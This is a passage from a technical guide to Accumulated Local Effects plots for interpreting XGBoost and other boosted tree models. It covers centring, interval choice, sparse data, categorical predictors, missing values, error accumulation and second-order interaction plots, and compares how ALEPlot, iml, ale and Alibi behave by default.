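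The two results are close only because we have the formula for f. PD uses the point (8, 1) at x₁ = 8 and (0, 9) at x₁ = 0, both far from any observation, where a fitted model could return almost anything. ALE never moves an observation farther than the width of its interval, so it moves (5, 7) to (3, 7) but not to (0, 7).

The M plot averages the predictions themselves within each interval. The means are 11.33, 19 and 23, a rise of 11.67. Because f is a sum, we can average each term separately.

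| Part of f | 0 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 8 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First tree, x₁ only | 1.33 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Second tree, x₂ only | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Third tree, both | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| M plot | 11.33 | 19 | 23 | 11.67 |

Just over half of the rise, 6 out of 11.67, is due to x₂ alone. It appears in the plot of x₁ because no observations in the first interval have x₂ above 5, while all of those in the last interval do. Another 3 comes from the interaction, which cannot be attributed to either predictor alone. The part due to x₁ alone is 2.67 instead of 4 because the observation at x₁ = 3 is already above the threshold of 2, which raises the average in the first interval to 1.33.

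Without the third tree, f would be additive. The average local effects would be 4, 0 and 0, and the ALE curve would rise by 4. The M plot would still rise by 8.67.

### Centring

The centring rule above evaluates the curve at the upper end of each observation's interval. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.ale* instead uses the midpoint between the curve's values at the two ends. According to a comment in the code, the R packages ALEPlot and iml use the same rule. With this rule, the average to subtract in the example is (3·2 + 3·5 + 3·6) / 9 = 4.33, and the curve becomes −4.33, −0.33, 1.67 and 1.67. The curve has the same shape as under the first rule, but every value is higher by 1.

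Both centring rules are approximations when the intervals are wide. In the additive version of the example, the first tree adds 4 for seven of the nine observations, an average of 3.11, so a perfectly centred curve would level off at 0.89. Centring on upper ends puts this level at 0, and centring on midpoints puts it at 0.67. Centring on upper ends is less accurate here because it counts the observations at 1 and 2 as though they had already passed the threshold. The discrepancy becomes negligible with narrower intervals.

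The height of each curve matters when adding the curves together. If f is additive, the mean prediction plus the ALE values of all predictors equals the prediction, as Seldon's guide points out. With only three intervals, that sum can be off by a constant. For most other purposes, and especially when comparing output from two packages, it is better to read differences between points on the curve, because they do not depend on the centring rule.

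### Number of predictions and code

ALE needs two predictions per observation, or 2n in total, however many intervals there are. PD needs n predictions for each of the K points on its curve, so with 50 points it needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE. If the analyst uses a finer grid for larger datasets, so that K grows in proportion to n, the number of predictions grows with n for ALE and with n² for PD.

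Apley timed both methods on the income model, which was fitted to about 30,000 observations. An ALE main effect with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds on a laptop. A PD curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes because it required 3 million predictions instead of 60,000. The ALE and PD curves were nearly identical for this model, so speed was the only advantage of ALE here. Second-order ALE, which shows the joint effect of two predictors beyond their separate curves, requires 4n predictions, compared with K²n for PD.

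Even when PD is feasible only on a subsample, an analyst can therefore often use all the data for ALE. This is useful in sparse regions, where a subsample may leave hardly any observations.

The following pseudocode computes the curve of predictor j for an XGBoost model with interval ends z.

```
function ale(model, X, j, z):            # z[0] < z[1] < ... < z[K]
    keep the rows of X in which predictor j is present
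    k    = number of the interval (z[k-1], z[k]] that holds each row
    low  = copy of X with predictor j set to z[k-1] in each row
    high = copy of X with predictor j set to z[k] in each row
    d    = predict(model, high, output_margin=True)
           - predict(model, low, output_margin=True)
    for m = 1 to K:
        step[m] = mean of d over the rows with k = m
    g = [0, step[1], step[1] + step[2], ...]
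    c = mean of g[k] over all rows
    return z, g - c
```

Seldon's code also makes two altered copies of the data and calls the model once on each. Two details can cause silent errors. If many observations share a value, several quantiles coincide, and the analyst has to remove the duplicates to avoid empty intervals. If a predictor is stored as integers, NumPy drops the decimals when the code writes an interval endpoint such as 62.5 into the copy, so the model receives 62. Converting the column to floating-point numbers first avoids this.

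### Unordered categories

A categorical predictor such as a flat's district has no numeric intervals, so to compute ALE the analyst must put the districts in some order and treat each adjacent pair in that order as an interval. One way to estimate the local effect for a pair is to take all the flats in both districts, set their district to the first and then to the second, and average the changes in prediction.

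The original R package, ALEPlot, uses the data to place categories next to each other if they are similar in the other predictors, according to its manual, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plots and Partial Dependence (PD) Plots* (Apley, 2018). It compares each pair of districts on every other predictor, for instance by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions of floor area. It then adds up these distances and arranges the districts along a line so that similar ones are close. This is meant to limit extrapolation, because a flat moved to a district with similar flats is more likely to stay inside the data envelope.

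Okoli (2026) advises against this method in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, the manual for the newer R package ale. The method uses every column in the dataset, so a column that the model ignores can change the order. Analysts can avoid this problem by passing only the model's predictors, as the ALEPlot manual specifies. Okoli prefers an order that is meaningful to the reader, and adds that the order affects only how the categories line up for comparison.

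That is true when the category has no interactions, but otherwise the order can change the size of the effects. Suppose there are two small flats in North, one small and one large flat in Centre, and two large flats in South. In the model, Centre adds 100 euros to the rent of any flat, South adds 200 to a large flat and nothing to a small one, and North adds nothing. The uncentred ALE values are as follows.

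| Order of districts | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, Centre, South | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| North, South, Centre | 0 | 50 | 100 |

For every flat, f is 100 euros higher in Centre than in North, but the second order gives a difference of only 50 euros. That order places South between North and Centre, so the difference is the sum of two steps, which average over different mixtures of small and large flats. If a conclusion is about two particular categories, it is safer to place them next to each other or compare them directly.

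XGBoost models often receive a category such as district as a set of 0/1 columns, one for each district. The code must then change the whole set together, because changing a single column would put a flat in two districts or in none.

### Missing values

XGBoost accepts missing values. At each split, it learns a default direction, left or right, for observations that lack the predictor used there. An ALE curve for that predictor can't include these observations, because an observation without a floor area, for example, doesn't fall in any interval on the horizontal axis.

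Rows missing floor area have to be left out of its curve, and the caption should state the share left out. Rows missing only other predictors can stay. Both copies of such a row have the same gap, so the model handles it the same way in both, and the difference between their predictions is still valid. Removing every incomplete row, as Apley did with the income data, is simpler, but the remaining rows may not be representative.

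If the model was trained with the gaps in place, filling them with the mean floor area is a worse solution, because it puts observations that the model handled as missing into the interval containing the mean. A code such as −999 would also distort the curve. The first interval would run from −999 to, say, 25 square metres, and its local effects would measure the difference between an unknown area and a small one. The curve would then begin with a large jump unrelated to size.

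Software packages handle missing values differently. The ale package now stops with a message when the data contain them, according to its change log on R-universe. Alibi's code has no step for handling them, and the NumPy function it uses to place quantiles returns no usable interval ends if even one value is missing.

### Log-odds or probability

For a classifier, the analyst must choose between the probability and log-odds scales before taking differences. Converting a finished log-odds curve to probabilities does not give the same result as computing the curve on the probability scale, because the average change in probability depends on each observation's starting prediction, which the log-odds curve does not include.

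The choice of scale also affects how well ALE protects against correlated predictors. Suppose that x₁ adds 1 to the log-odds at a low threshold and another 1 at a high one, and that a correlated predictor x₂ adds 3 for observations near the high threshold. The log-odds might then rise from −4 to −3 at the first threshold and from 0 to 1 at the second. On the log-odds scale, the ALE curve of x₁ correctly has two equal steps. On the probability scale, the second step is almost eight times as high as the first, because x₂ has moved those observations to a range where probabilities change quickly with the log-odds.

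Log-odds are therefore the better scale for examining how a boosted classifier uses its predictors, because its trees add up on that scale. The probability curve measures how much the predicted probabilities of actual observations change, so the influence of x₂ is legitimate there. A report can show both curves if the axis labels identify the scale of each.

A model with more than two classes has one curve per class. Each observation's predicted probabilities sum to 1, so on the probability scale the curves sum to zero at every point, and when one class's curve rises, at least one other must fall.

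### What current packages do by default

*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques based on accumulated local effects (ALE)* (Okoli, 2024) lists nine software packages that compute ALE. The table compares four of them. The iml entries come from its manual, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Schratz, 2025), and the Alibi entries come from its guide, its code and Seldon's reference page, *alibi.explainers.ale*.

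| Package | Intervals for a numeric predictor | Unordered categories | Scale for a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPlot 1.1 (R) | 40, fewer if values repeat | Ordered by similarity | Whatever the user's prediction function returns |
| iml 0.11.4 (R) | Grid size of 20 | Ordered by similarity | Whatever the user's model object returns |
| ale 0.6.0 (R) | Up to 1,000 | Order of the levels, or alphabetical for text | The model's "response" type, usually a probability |
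| Alibi (Python) | As many as leave more than 4 observations in each | Not supported | Whatever the user's prediction function returns |

ALEPlot is no longer on CRAN, the main repository for R packages. The ale change log recorded its removal in August 2025. The ALEPlot manual has an example that converts predicted probabilities to log-odds before computing the curves. XGBoost users can copy that conversion or get log-odds directly by setting `output_margin=True`.

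The iml package offers several kinds of effect plot and uses ALE by default. Casalicchio and colleagues prefer ALE to PD because, they say, it is faster and is unbiased when predictors are correlated. ALE is generally faster, but additive recovery supports the claim about bias only for predictors without interactions. The package places interval ends at quantiles, as SLDS LMU's *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* explains, and keeps ordered categories in their given order.

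In the ale package, the default maximum number of intervals was 10 in version 0.5.3, according to its manual, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (Okoli, 2025). Version 0.6.0 (November 2026) raised it to 1,000 for main effects. The package also centres its plots on the median outcome instead of zero, so the vertical axis is in the units of the outcome. Setting `ale_centre = "zero"` restores the usual centring on zero.

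Alibi handles only numeric predictors properly. Seldon warns in its guide that results for categorical columns would be misleading because there is no consistent ALE formulation for them, but users have to exclude those columns themselves. If a numeric predictor has ten or fewer distinct values, Alibi uses those values as the interval ends, and the minimum number of observations no longer applies. For a predictor that never varies, Alibi creates an artificial interval at least 0.2 wide around the single value and computes a local effect there, so the resulting curve is pure extrapolation.

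These defaults can produce noticeably different plots of the same model. For a predictor with 1,000 distinct values in 1,000 rows, ALEPlot averages over 25 observations per interval, ale 0.5.3 over about 100, and Alibi over as few as five. In ale 0.6.0, an interval may contain a single observation, whose local effect is then the interval's average.

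## Choosing intervals and detecting sparse regions

The interval endpoints determine how far ALE moves each observation and how many observations it averages in each interval. Wide intervals can hide changes in f and move observations outside the data envelope, while narrow ones leave few observations to average. The same number of intervals can be too small for one part of a predictor's range and too large for another.

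### Quantile and equal-width intervals

Suppose the 1,000 flats have floor areas from 20 to 220 square metres. Of these, 800 are up to 100 square metres and another 100 are between 100 and 120. The next five bands of 20 square metres contain 60, 24, 10, 4 and 2 flats.

Ten equal-width intervals would each cover 20 square metres, so the last average would be taken over only two flats. Ten quantile intervals would each hold 100 flats, but the last would run from 120 to 220 square metres. ALE would then compute a prediction for a flat of 125 square metres as if it measured 220, and the plot would show a single straight line over half of its horizontal axis.

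ALE intervals are usually based on quantiles. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, divides each continuous predictor into 20 quantile intervals. In *An Explainable Multi-Task Similarity Measure*, Hidalgo and Rodriguez (2026) compare the ALE curves of models trained for different tasks. They preferred intervals of equal width because the number of observations in each interval then shows how the data are distributed, as in a histogram. They also note that some segments of a curve may be based on very few observations.

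They propose a weight to allow for this, calculated by dividing the larger of the two tasks' shares of observations in a segment by the smaller. A segment with 0.1% of each task's observations therefore gets a weight of 1, as does a segment with 20% of each. The weight reflects differences in density between the two datasets, so it can miss segments that are sparse in both.

### What a wide interval hides

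ALE evaluates f only at the ends of each interval, so it misses any change that reverses within the interval. SLDS LMU illustrates this with a function that equals 10 when x₁ is between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 everywhere else. With 100 observations spread over 0 to 10, the ALE curve was flat at both 20 and 30 quantile intervals because the raised stretch lay inside one interval, where the step up and the step down cancelled. The bump appeared at 50 intervals, but only because the two observations in the raised stretch happened to fall into different intervals.

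A boosted tree model can contain bumps like this, for example where a few unusual flats have their own leaf. The analyst can check for them using the model's stored split thresholds, which XGBoost's `trees_to_dataframe` method lists in Python. If each interval contains at most one threshold for the plotted predictor, a step up and a step down cannot cancel inside an interval. With the default limit of 256 bins, a continuous predictor has at most about 255 distinct thresholds, so intervals this narrow are often feasible with tens of thousands of observations but rarely with a few hundred.

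More intervals do not help where there are no observations to define them. In another SLDS LMU example, 1,000 values of x₁ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and f oscillates rapidly in x₁. With 20 quantile intervals, the curve missed almost all of the oscillations. With 100, it was reasonable between about 6 and 14 but still wrong farther out. Even 1,000 intervals, one per observation, did not reproduce the oscillations near the ends. The example shows that quantile intervals are widest where data are sparsest, although a fitted tree model is unlikely to have so much detail in the tails because it needs observations to place splits there.

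Interval width also matters when predictors are correlated. ALE moves each observation across its interval while holding the other predictors fixed, so it avoids extrapolation only if the intervals are narrow compared with the conditional spread of those predictors. In Apley's example with the predictors along the line x₁ = x₂, the standard deviation of x₂ at a given x₁ is about 0.07. With five intervals, each about 0.2 wide, an observation can move nearly three standard deviations. With 50 intervals, the largest move is about 0.02, or 0.3 standard deviations, but each interval then contains only four of the 200 observations.

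### Ties and empty intervals

Quantile intervals do not always hold the same number of observations when a predictor's values repeat. Apley writes that they do, and that main-effect plots therefore need no check for empty regions. With equal counts, Apley's 500 intervals would each hold about 60 people in the income data. But education has only 16 levels, so it can have at most 16 distinct intervals, and the number of people in each depends on how many reached each level.

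Ties can also change which observations determine a step. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 flats have no balcony, and the analyst requests ten quantile intervals for balcony area. The first six quantiles are all zero. After the code removes duplicates, the first interval above zero might run from 0 to 4 square metres and contain 100 flats with small balconies. If that interval includes its lower endpoint of zero, it also contains the 600 flats without balconies, and the step from 0 to 4 averages over 700 flats. If the code starts the first interval just below zero, as in Apley's definition, those 600 flats get their own interval of almost no width, and the step from 0 to 4 averages over only the 100 flats with small balconies.

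These averages can differ if balconies interact with other predictors. One mainly describes what the model predicts when a flat without a balcony gains one, and the other what it predicts when a flat with a small balcony loses it. For a predictor with many zeros, it is clearer to compute this first step separately and state which flats the average includes.

Empty intervals do not arise from quantiles of the same data once duplicates are gone. They do arise with equal widths, with interval ends that the user supplies, and when an analyst takes the ends from one dataset and applies them to another. An empty interval has no average local effect, and there are three common ways to handle this in code:

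- leave the average undefined, which makes every later value of the running sum undefined too;
- set it to zero, which assumes that the prediction does not change there;
- copy the value of a neighbouring interval, which assumes that the same change continues.

None of these is an estimate from data in that interval. According to the change log of the R package effectplots on R-universe, the package had an error, since corrected, in computing ALE with empty intervals at the border, which user-defined breaks could produce.

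*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* identifies empty intervals as a source of bias, separate from the bias caused by wide intervals. In its simulations, the error for a predictor without interactions dropped sharply once there were as many observations as intervals. The paper suggests that this may be because every interval could then contain at least one observation, which is enough for such a predictor.

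### A gap in the data

An interval can contain many observations and still span a range with no data. Suppose a dataset contains 50 flats spread evenly over distances of 0 to 10 kilometres from a city centre, and 50 in a town 50 to 60 kilometres away. The following table shows the result of dividing the data into five quantile intervals.

| Interval (km) | Flats | Width (km) | Longest gap between neighbouring flats (km) |
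|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4–8 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 8–52 | 20 | 44 | 40 |
| 52–56 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 56–60 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

The counts are all equal, so they don't reveal the gap. But the middle interval contains ten city flats and ten town flats, and ALE evaluates each one at both 8 and 52 kilometres. Each local effect therefore compares a prediction for a flat on its own side of the gap with one for the same flat on the other side.

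This matters if the two groups also differ in other ways. Suppose the city flats have no gardens and rent for 1,000 euros, while the town flats all have gardens. At every distance, half of the town flats have gardens of over 100 square metres and rent for 700 euros, and the other half rent for 600.

Two trees fit these rents perfectly. One splits on distance at 30 kilometres, then splits the town flats on garden size, and predicts 1,000 euros for a city flat with a large garden. The other splits on garden size first and predicts 700 euros for any flat with a large garden. The data contains no city flats with large gardens, so it gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

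The change that ALE assigns to the gap depends on the tree and on the number of intervals.

| Quantile intervals | Flats in the interval across the gap | Change, tree that splits on distance first | Change, tree that splits on garden first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 city, 10 town | −375 euros | −300 euros |
| 10 | 10 town | −350 euros | −200 euros |

With ten intervals, one interval ends at the last city flat. The interval across the gap then contains only town flats, so the average gives more weight to the disputed prediction. Adding more intervals does not remove the problem, because even with 100 intervals, one for each flat, one of them would have to run from about 10 to 50 kilometres.

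PD is criticised for this kind of extrapolation, although here it affects only one interval rather than the whole curve. The data give good support for the shape of the ALE curve within the city and within the town, but not for the height of one part relative to the other. The plot also joins 8 and 52 kilometres with a sloping line, as if rent declined gradually with distance, while both trees have a single jump at 30 kilometres.

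Five 12-kilometre intervals would reveal the gap, because the middle three would be empty. But setting the effects of those three to zero would give a worse result, because the model's only split on distance lies in one of them. The curve would be flat from 0 to 60 kilometres, and distance would appear to have no effect on rent. Copying the effect from the nearest occupied interval would give the same flat line, since predictions do not change with distance within the city or the town.

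### How errors accumulate

Even without gaps, an average over a few observations is uncertain, and the running sum passes this uncertainty on. Let s_k be the standard deviation of the local effects in interval k, and n_k the number of observations there. With a fixed model and fixed intervals, and given the counts, the averages in different intervals are independent, so their variances add up:

Var[g(z_k)] = s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + … + s_k²/n_k

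*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* derives this sum, which leaves out the variation from refitting the model to new data. Each s_k is zero if the plotted predictor has no interactions, so for an additive model the uncentred curve has no sampling error, provided no interval is empty.

For example, if s is 0.4 in every interval, an interval of 50 observations contributes a variance of 0.4²/50 = 0.0032. After 20 such intervals, the total variance is 0.064, which is a standard error of 0.25. One more interval with only two observations adds 0.08, more than the other 20 combined, and raises the standard error to 0.38.

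An error in one interval shifts every later uncentred value by the same amount. If an interval's average is too high by e, and a share p of the observations lies in that interval or beyond it, the centred curve is too low by p·e before the interval and too high by (1 − p)·e after it. In a sparse tail, p is close to 0 (upper tail) or 1 (lower tail), so nearly all of the error stays in that tail. A sparse interval in the middle is more harmful because it shifts the two halves of the curve relative to each other, although the slopes within each half are unaffected.

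Another SLDS LMU example shows how large these errors can be for step functions. Both predictors range from 0 to 10, and x₂ lies within 3 of x₁. The function has steps at x₁ = 3.3 and x₁ = 6.7 whose sizes depend on x₂. At 3.3, the step raises the prediction by 3 if x₂ is in the middle third of its range and lowers it by 2 if x₂ is in the lowest third. About half of the nearby observations are in each group, so the average step should be about +0.5. At 6.7, the changes are −3 and +1, again in roughly equal shares, so the average is about −1.

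With 100 observations and 20 intervals, five observations determined the step at 3.3. All five happened to have x₂ in the middle third, so the estimate was +3. With 50 intervals, two observations determined the step at 6.7, and the estimate was −3, again because of where their x₂ values happened to fall. SLDS LMU notes that a slightly higher x₂ for one of those two observations would have changed the estimate from −3 to −1.

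The standard error formula would not have revealed the problem in either case, because the five local effects were all +3 and the two were both −3, so the estimated s was 0. With two observations from two equally common groups, the estimate is 0 half of the time. It is safer to estimate s from a wider neighbourhood than from the sparse interval alone. With the true standard deviation of 2.5 for the step at 3.3, the standard error for five observations is 1.1.

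Adding intervals can make the curve much noisier if the model has even one large split, but it matters little if the model is smooth. For a smooth function, halving an interval's width roughly halves the local effects and their standard deviation. This offsets the smaller counts and the additional terms in the sum, so the standard error at the far end of the curve barely changes. At a step, the local effects stay the same size as the interval narrows, so the smaller count raises the standard error. With 1,000 observations and a standard deviation of 2.5 among the local effects in the interval containing the step, the standard error is 0.25 with ten intervals and 1.1 with 200. A boosted model with many small steps lies somewhere between these cases.

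### Intervals of variable width

A possible solution is to use narrow intervals only where the curve bends. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, developed an algorithm that does this for differentiable models. For these models, the local effect is the derivative at each observation's own values, and the algorithm chooses the interval ends that minimise

Σ_k (1 − α · n_k/n) · s_k² · (z_k − z_{k−1})

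where s_k² is now the variance of the derivatives in interval k. This variance has two parts. One is the real disagreement between observations with the same value of x₁, which comes from interactions. The other is the change in the average derivative across the interval, which the straight line in the plot hides. The total of the real disagreement, weighted by width, is the same for every division of the range. Minimising the weighted sum of variances therefore minimises the hidden change.

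The factor in brackets is a discount for intervals with many observations, so the algorithm merges intervals when merging would otherwise raise the objective only slightly. The suggested α of 0.2 allows a discount of up to 20%. Each interval must also contain a minimum number of observations, typically n/20, which limits the curve to 20 intervals. The algorithm divides the range into small equal steps and uses dynamic programming to find the best way to combine them into intervals. With up to about 100 steps, this takes a few seconds, because the algorithm computes the derivatives only once.

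In one test, the effect of x₁ had five linear pieces with slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5. Two were 0.05 wide and the last was 0.5. Over 30 runs with 500 observations each, variable intervals estimated both the average slope and its standard deviation more accurately than any number of equal-width intervals. When the effect was a smooth curve, 4x₁², variable intervals came close to the best equal-width result. Gkolemis and colleagues also fitted a neural network to California house prices and compared curves from random samples of 1,000 observations with a curve from all 15,639. For latitude and median income, variable intervals did better than almost every equal-width alternative.

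All of these comparisons were with equal-width intervals, so they do not show how much variable intervals improve on quantiles. They also do not apply directly to boosted trees, whose derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Replacing the derivatives with ordinary ALE differences would not work either, because for a predictor without interactions, every observation in an interval has the same difference, however much the function varies inside it. The variances, and therefore the whole sum, would be zero for every division, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing one.

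For a boosted model, an analyst can choose intervals by hand, starting from a fine grid, keeping interval ends on both sides of large steps, and merging neighbouring intervals where the curve is nearly straight or the counts are low. Merging should stop before an interval spans a gap or becomes wide compared with the spread of a correlated predictor.

### Empty cells in two-predictor grids

Sparsity is much more severe in second-order ALE, which divides the plane of two predictors into K² cells. ALE moves each observation to the four corners of its cell, so it cannot estimate a local effect in an empty cell. With 50 intervals per predictor there are 2,500 cells, so a dataset of 1,000 flats leaves at least 1,500 empty. About two thirds would be empty on average even if the predictors were independent. Correlation leaves more cells empty, particularly in the corners of the grid. In the income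 data, 30,162 people give an average of 12 per cell for age and hours worked, but some cells were still empty.

Apley fills each empty cell with the average local effect of the nearest occupied one, because the running sum needs a value in every cell. Apley then covers the empty cells with black rectangles, or alternatively suggests adding the observations as points. The covering is essential because without it a reader sees a complete surface and cannot tell that the values in an empty corner come from cells elsewhere. If an empty cell lies between occupied ones, the running sum also carries its borrowed value into the occupied cells beyond it.

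One can avoid filling by dividing each cell's local effect by the cell's dimensions and plotting the results without adding them up. Apley advises against this for trees because taking differences exaggerates their jumps and makes the plot hard to read. A coarser grid is usually more useful. With ten intervals per predictor, the 1,000 flats would average ten per cell, although many cells would still be empty if the predictors were strongly correlated.

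Black rectangles mark only the cells with no observations. A cell with one observation therefore looks as reliable as a cell with 50. Plotting the observations, or masking cells with fewer than a minimum number, shows more clearly where the data support the estimates.

### Checking a curve before reading it

The checks begin with a table of the intervals. The following pseudocode computes four quantities for each interval, using the interval endpoints z and the local effects d from the ALE calculation.

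```
for k = 1 to K:
    count[k] = number of observations in interval k
    width[k] = z[k] - z[k-1]
    gap[k]   = longest stretch from z[k-1] to z[k]
               with no observed value inside it
    s[k]     = standard deviation of d in interval k
print z, count, width, gap, s
```

A low count in an interval suggests sampling error, and a large width or gap suggests extrapolation. No minimum count suits every predictor. To keep the standard error of an interval's average below e, an analyst needs about (s/e)² observations, where s is the standard deviation of the local effects in that interval. With s = 0.4 and a limit of 0.05, the minimum is 64. Seldon warns that having too few observations per interval makes the local estimates less accurate, while having too many means averaging over large parts of the range. Alibi's default of just over four observations per interval is enough only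 if the predictor has weak interactions.

The next step is to draw a rug, a row of short ticks along the horizontal axis with one tick per observation. In large datasets the ticks merge into a solid bar, so a histogram is easier to read. Hidalgo and Rodriguez draw the density of each predictor below its ALE curve. Alibi marks the deciles instead, to show where the curve relies more on interpolation. In the floor-area example, however, no decile would fall between 120 and 220 square metres, so the marks would not show that most of the flats in that range are near 120.

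The analyst can then recompute the curve with, for example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 quantile intervals. If there are no ties, each set of interval ends includes the previous set, so the uncentred curves can be compared at the points they share. New detail between those points is shape that the coarser intervals did not show. Changes at the shared points must come from interactions, through either sampling error or the different mix of observations in each interval, because the uncentred values of a predictor without interactions are the same there for any number of intervals. If the values settle as K increases, the coarse intervals were too wide, but if they start to fluctuate, the fine intervals hold too few observations.

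Stretches of the curve with too few observations should be marked or removed. At the ends, a dashed line or grey shading is often enough, with the number of observations in the caption. A flat tail needs the same marking, because a tree model may have had too few observations to split there. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* leaves out the first and last grid points to avoid boundary effects. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) goes further and summarises each curve by the difference between its values at the predictor's 10th and 90th percentiles.

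Percentile limits remove thin tails but do not detect gaps. In the example with the city and the town, the 10th and 90th percentiles are at about 2 and 58 kilometres, so a summary between those limits would include the entire unsupported change. It is better here to break the line at the gap and compute a separate curve for each group of flats, centred on that group. The heights of the two curves then cannot be compared with each other.

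The last check is a scatter plot of the plotted predictor against each predictor strongly correlated with it, with vertical lines at the interval ends. For a sample of observations, the analyst draws a horizontal segment through each one, spanning its interval. ALE evaluates f at the two ends of these segments. If many of the ends lie outside the cloud of points, the intervals there are too wide, even if every interval contains many observations. The analyst can divide these intervals if there are enough observations, or cut the curve there if there are not.

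## Reading the curves and the interaction plots

The difference in height between two points on an ALE curve is what matters, and it is in the units of the prediction function f. An interaction plot shows how such differences depend on a second predictor. It leaves out the main effects, so a reader has to add the main-effect curves back before drawing conclusions about the prediction.

### Heights, slopes and jumps

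Zero on the vertical axis is the curve's average over the data, so its position depends on the mix of observations, and the point where a curve crosses it is not a threshold in the model. In the earlier rent example, floor area contributes 600, 800 or 1,000 euros in three size bands, which hold 30%, 50% and 20% of the flats. The average contribution is 780 euros, so the centred curve has heights of −180, 20 and 220. In another city with the same f but shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would be 700 euros and the heights −100, 100 and 300. The middle band is close to zero in the first city and well above it in the second, although in both it adds 200 euros more than the lowest band and 200 less than the highest.

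The slope of the curve is the change in the prediction per unit of the predictor. A rise of 200 euros over 50 square metres is a slope of 4 euros per square metre, averaged over the flats in that part of the range. Where a curve is below zero but rising, a higher value of the predictor still raises the prediction. Readers sometimes miss this because they confuse the curve's height with its slope.

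The units depend on what f returns. On the log-odds scale, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If the model predicts the logarithm of a count, the same rise multiplies the predicted count by the same factor. On the probability scale, a rise of 0.05 is 5 percentage points.

In a boosted tree model, a jump within one interval comes from a single large split or from many trees with thresholds close together. For an ordered predictor such as education level, the jump is the difference between two neighbouring levels. For a continuous predictor, the analyst should check how many observations the interval contains. The stored thresholds show exactly where the jump occurs.

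### Flat stretches

A curve can be flat because the predictor has no effect, because there are too few observations, because effects in opposite directions cancel, or because other predictors in the model already account for the difference.

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, give an example of the last case. They fitted LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, to Portuguese administrative wage data and examined the model with PD and ALE plots. Larger firms usually pay more, but this premium vanished once the model included other characteristics of workers and firms. Bakirov and colleagues suggest that larger firms employ more skilled workers and have other traits that go with high wages, so size has no direct effect.

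The flat curve for firm size is compatible with higher average pay at large firms, because it shows how predicted pay changes with size when the other predictors are held fixed. Size could still affect pay through another predictor in the model, such as revenue per worker. If growth makes a firm more productive and productive firms pay more, the curve for size leaves out that part of the effect.

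### Different observations at each point

An ALE curve adds up effects estimated from different observations in each interval, so across many intervals it may not match how the prediction would change for any single observation.

Suppose a model adds 10 euros of rent per floor in buildings with a lift and subtracts 10 euros per floor in buildings without one. In the data, flats up to the fourth floor have no lift, and all higher flats have one. The ALE curve for floor falls by 40 euros from the ground floor to the fourth and then rises by 10 euros per floor. The curve is V-shaped even though the predicted rent for any one flat would only rise or only fall with floor, depending on whether the building has a lift.

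The curve is still correct for small changes in floor. One more floor does lower the prediction for a third-floor flat without a lift. But the difference between the ground floor and the eighth does not describe any flat. ICE curves would show the two straight paths, but they require predictions for combinations that do not occur, such as an eighth-floor flat without a lift. If the plotted predictor has no interactions, every observation has the same path and the problem disappears.

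### The four-corner difference

Second-order ALE is the part of the joint effect of two predictors that their two main-effect curves do not show. Its local effects compare the predictions at the four corners of each observation's cell. Let z_{k−1} and z_k be the ends of the cell for x₁, let w_{m−1} and w_m be its ends for x₂, and let xᵢ stand for the observation's other predictors. The local effect is then

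[f(z_k, w_m, xᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, w_m, xᵢ)] − [f(z_k, w_{m−1}, xᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, w_{m−1}, xᵢ)]

The left bracket is the effect of x₁ at the upper value of x₂, and the right bracket is its effect at the lower value. Their difference is the amount by which x₂ changes the effect of x₁. Swapping the two predictors gives the same number. Any part of f that involves only one of x₁ and x₂ cancels, even if it also involves other predictors.

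The next step is to average these differences within each cell and add up the averages in both directions, starting from the lower left corner of the grid. The resulting raw surface is always zero along the left and bottom edges, so its shape depends on where the grid starts. For f = x₁x₂ and a grid that starts at (a, b), it is

(x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) = x₁x₂ − b·x₁ − a·x₂ + ab

The terms b·x₁ and a·x₂ arise only from the choice of starting corner, and each involves a single predictor. Apley removes such terms by computing the ALE main effects of the raw surface and subtracting both. Subtracting only one would leave a term in the other predictor. A final shift gives the surface a mean of zero. The surface then has no main effects, so adding it to the two main-effect curves does not count them twice.

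For example, suppose a fourth room adds 160 euros to the predicted rent of a 120-square-metre flat but nothing to that of a 60-square-metre flat. If the four kinds of flat in the table are equally common and each main effect averages over all of them, the prediction splits up as follows.

| Flat | Mean prediction | Floor area | Rooms | Interaction | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m², 3 rooms | 1,140 | −240 | −40 | +40 | 900 |
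| 60 m², 4 rooms | 1,140 | −240 | +40 | −40 | 900 |
| 120 m², 3 rooms | 1,140 | +240 | −40 | −40 | 1,300 |
| 120 m², 4 rooms | 1,140 | +240 | +40 | +40 | 1,460 |

The four-corner difference is (1,460 − 900) − (1,300 − 900) = 160. For the small flat, the interaction falls by 80 euros when a fourth room is added, but the rooms curve rises by 80, so the predicted rent stays the same. Someone looking only at the interaction plot might conclude that the extra room lowers the rent.

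An analyst can avoid this misreading by also plotting the joint effect, which is the mean prediction plus both main effects and the interaction. The interaction plot makes it easier to see where the effect of one predictor changes, and the joint plot shows the resulting predictions.

### Age, education and working hours

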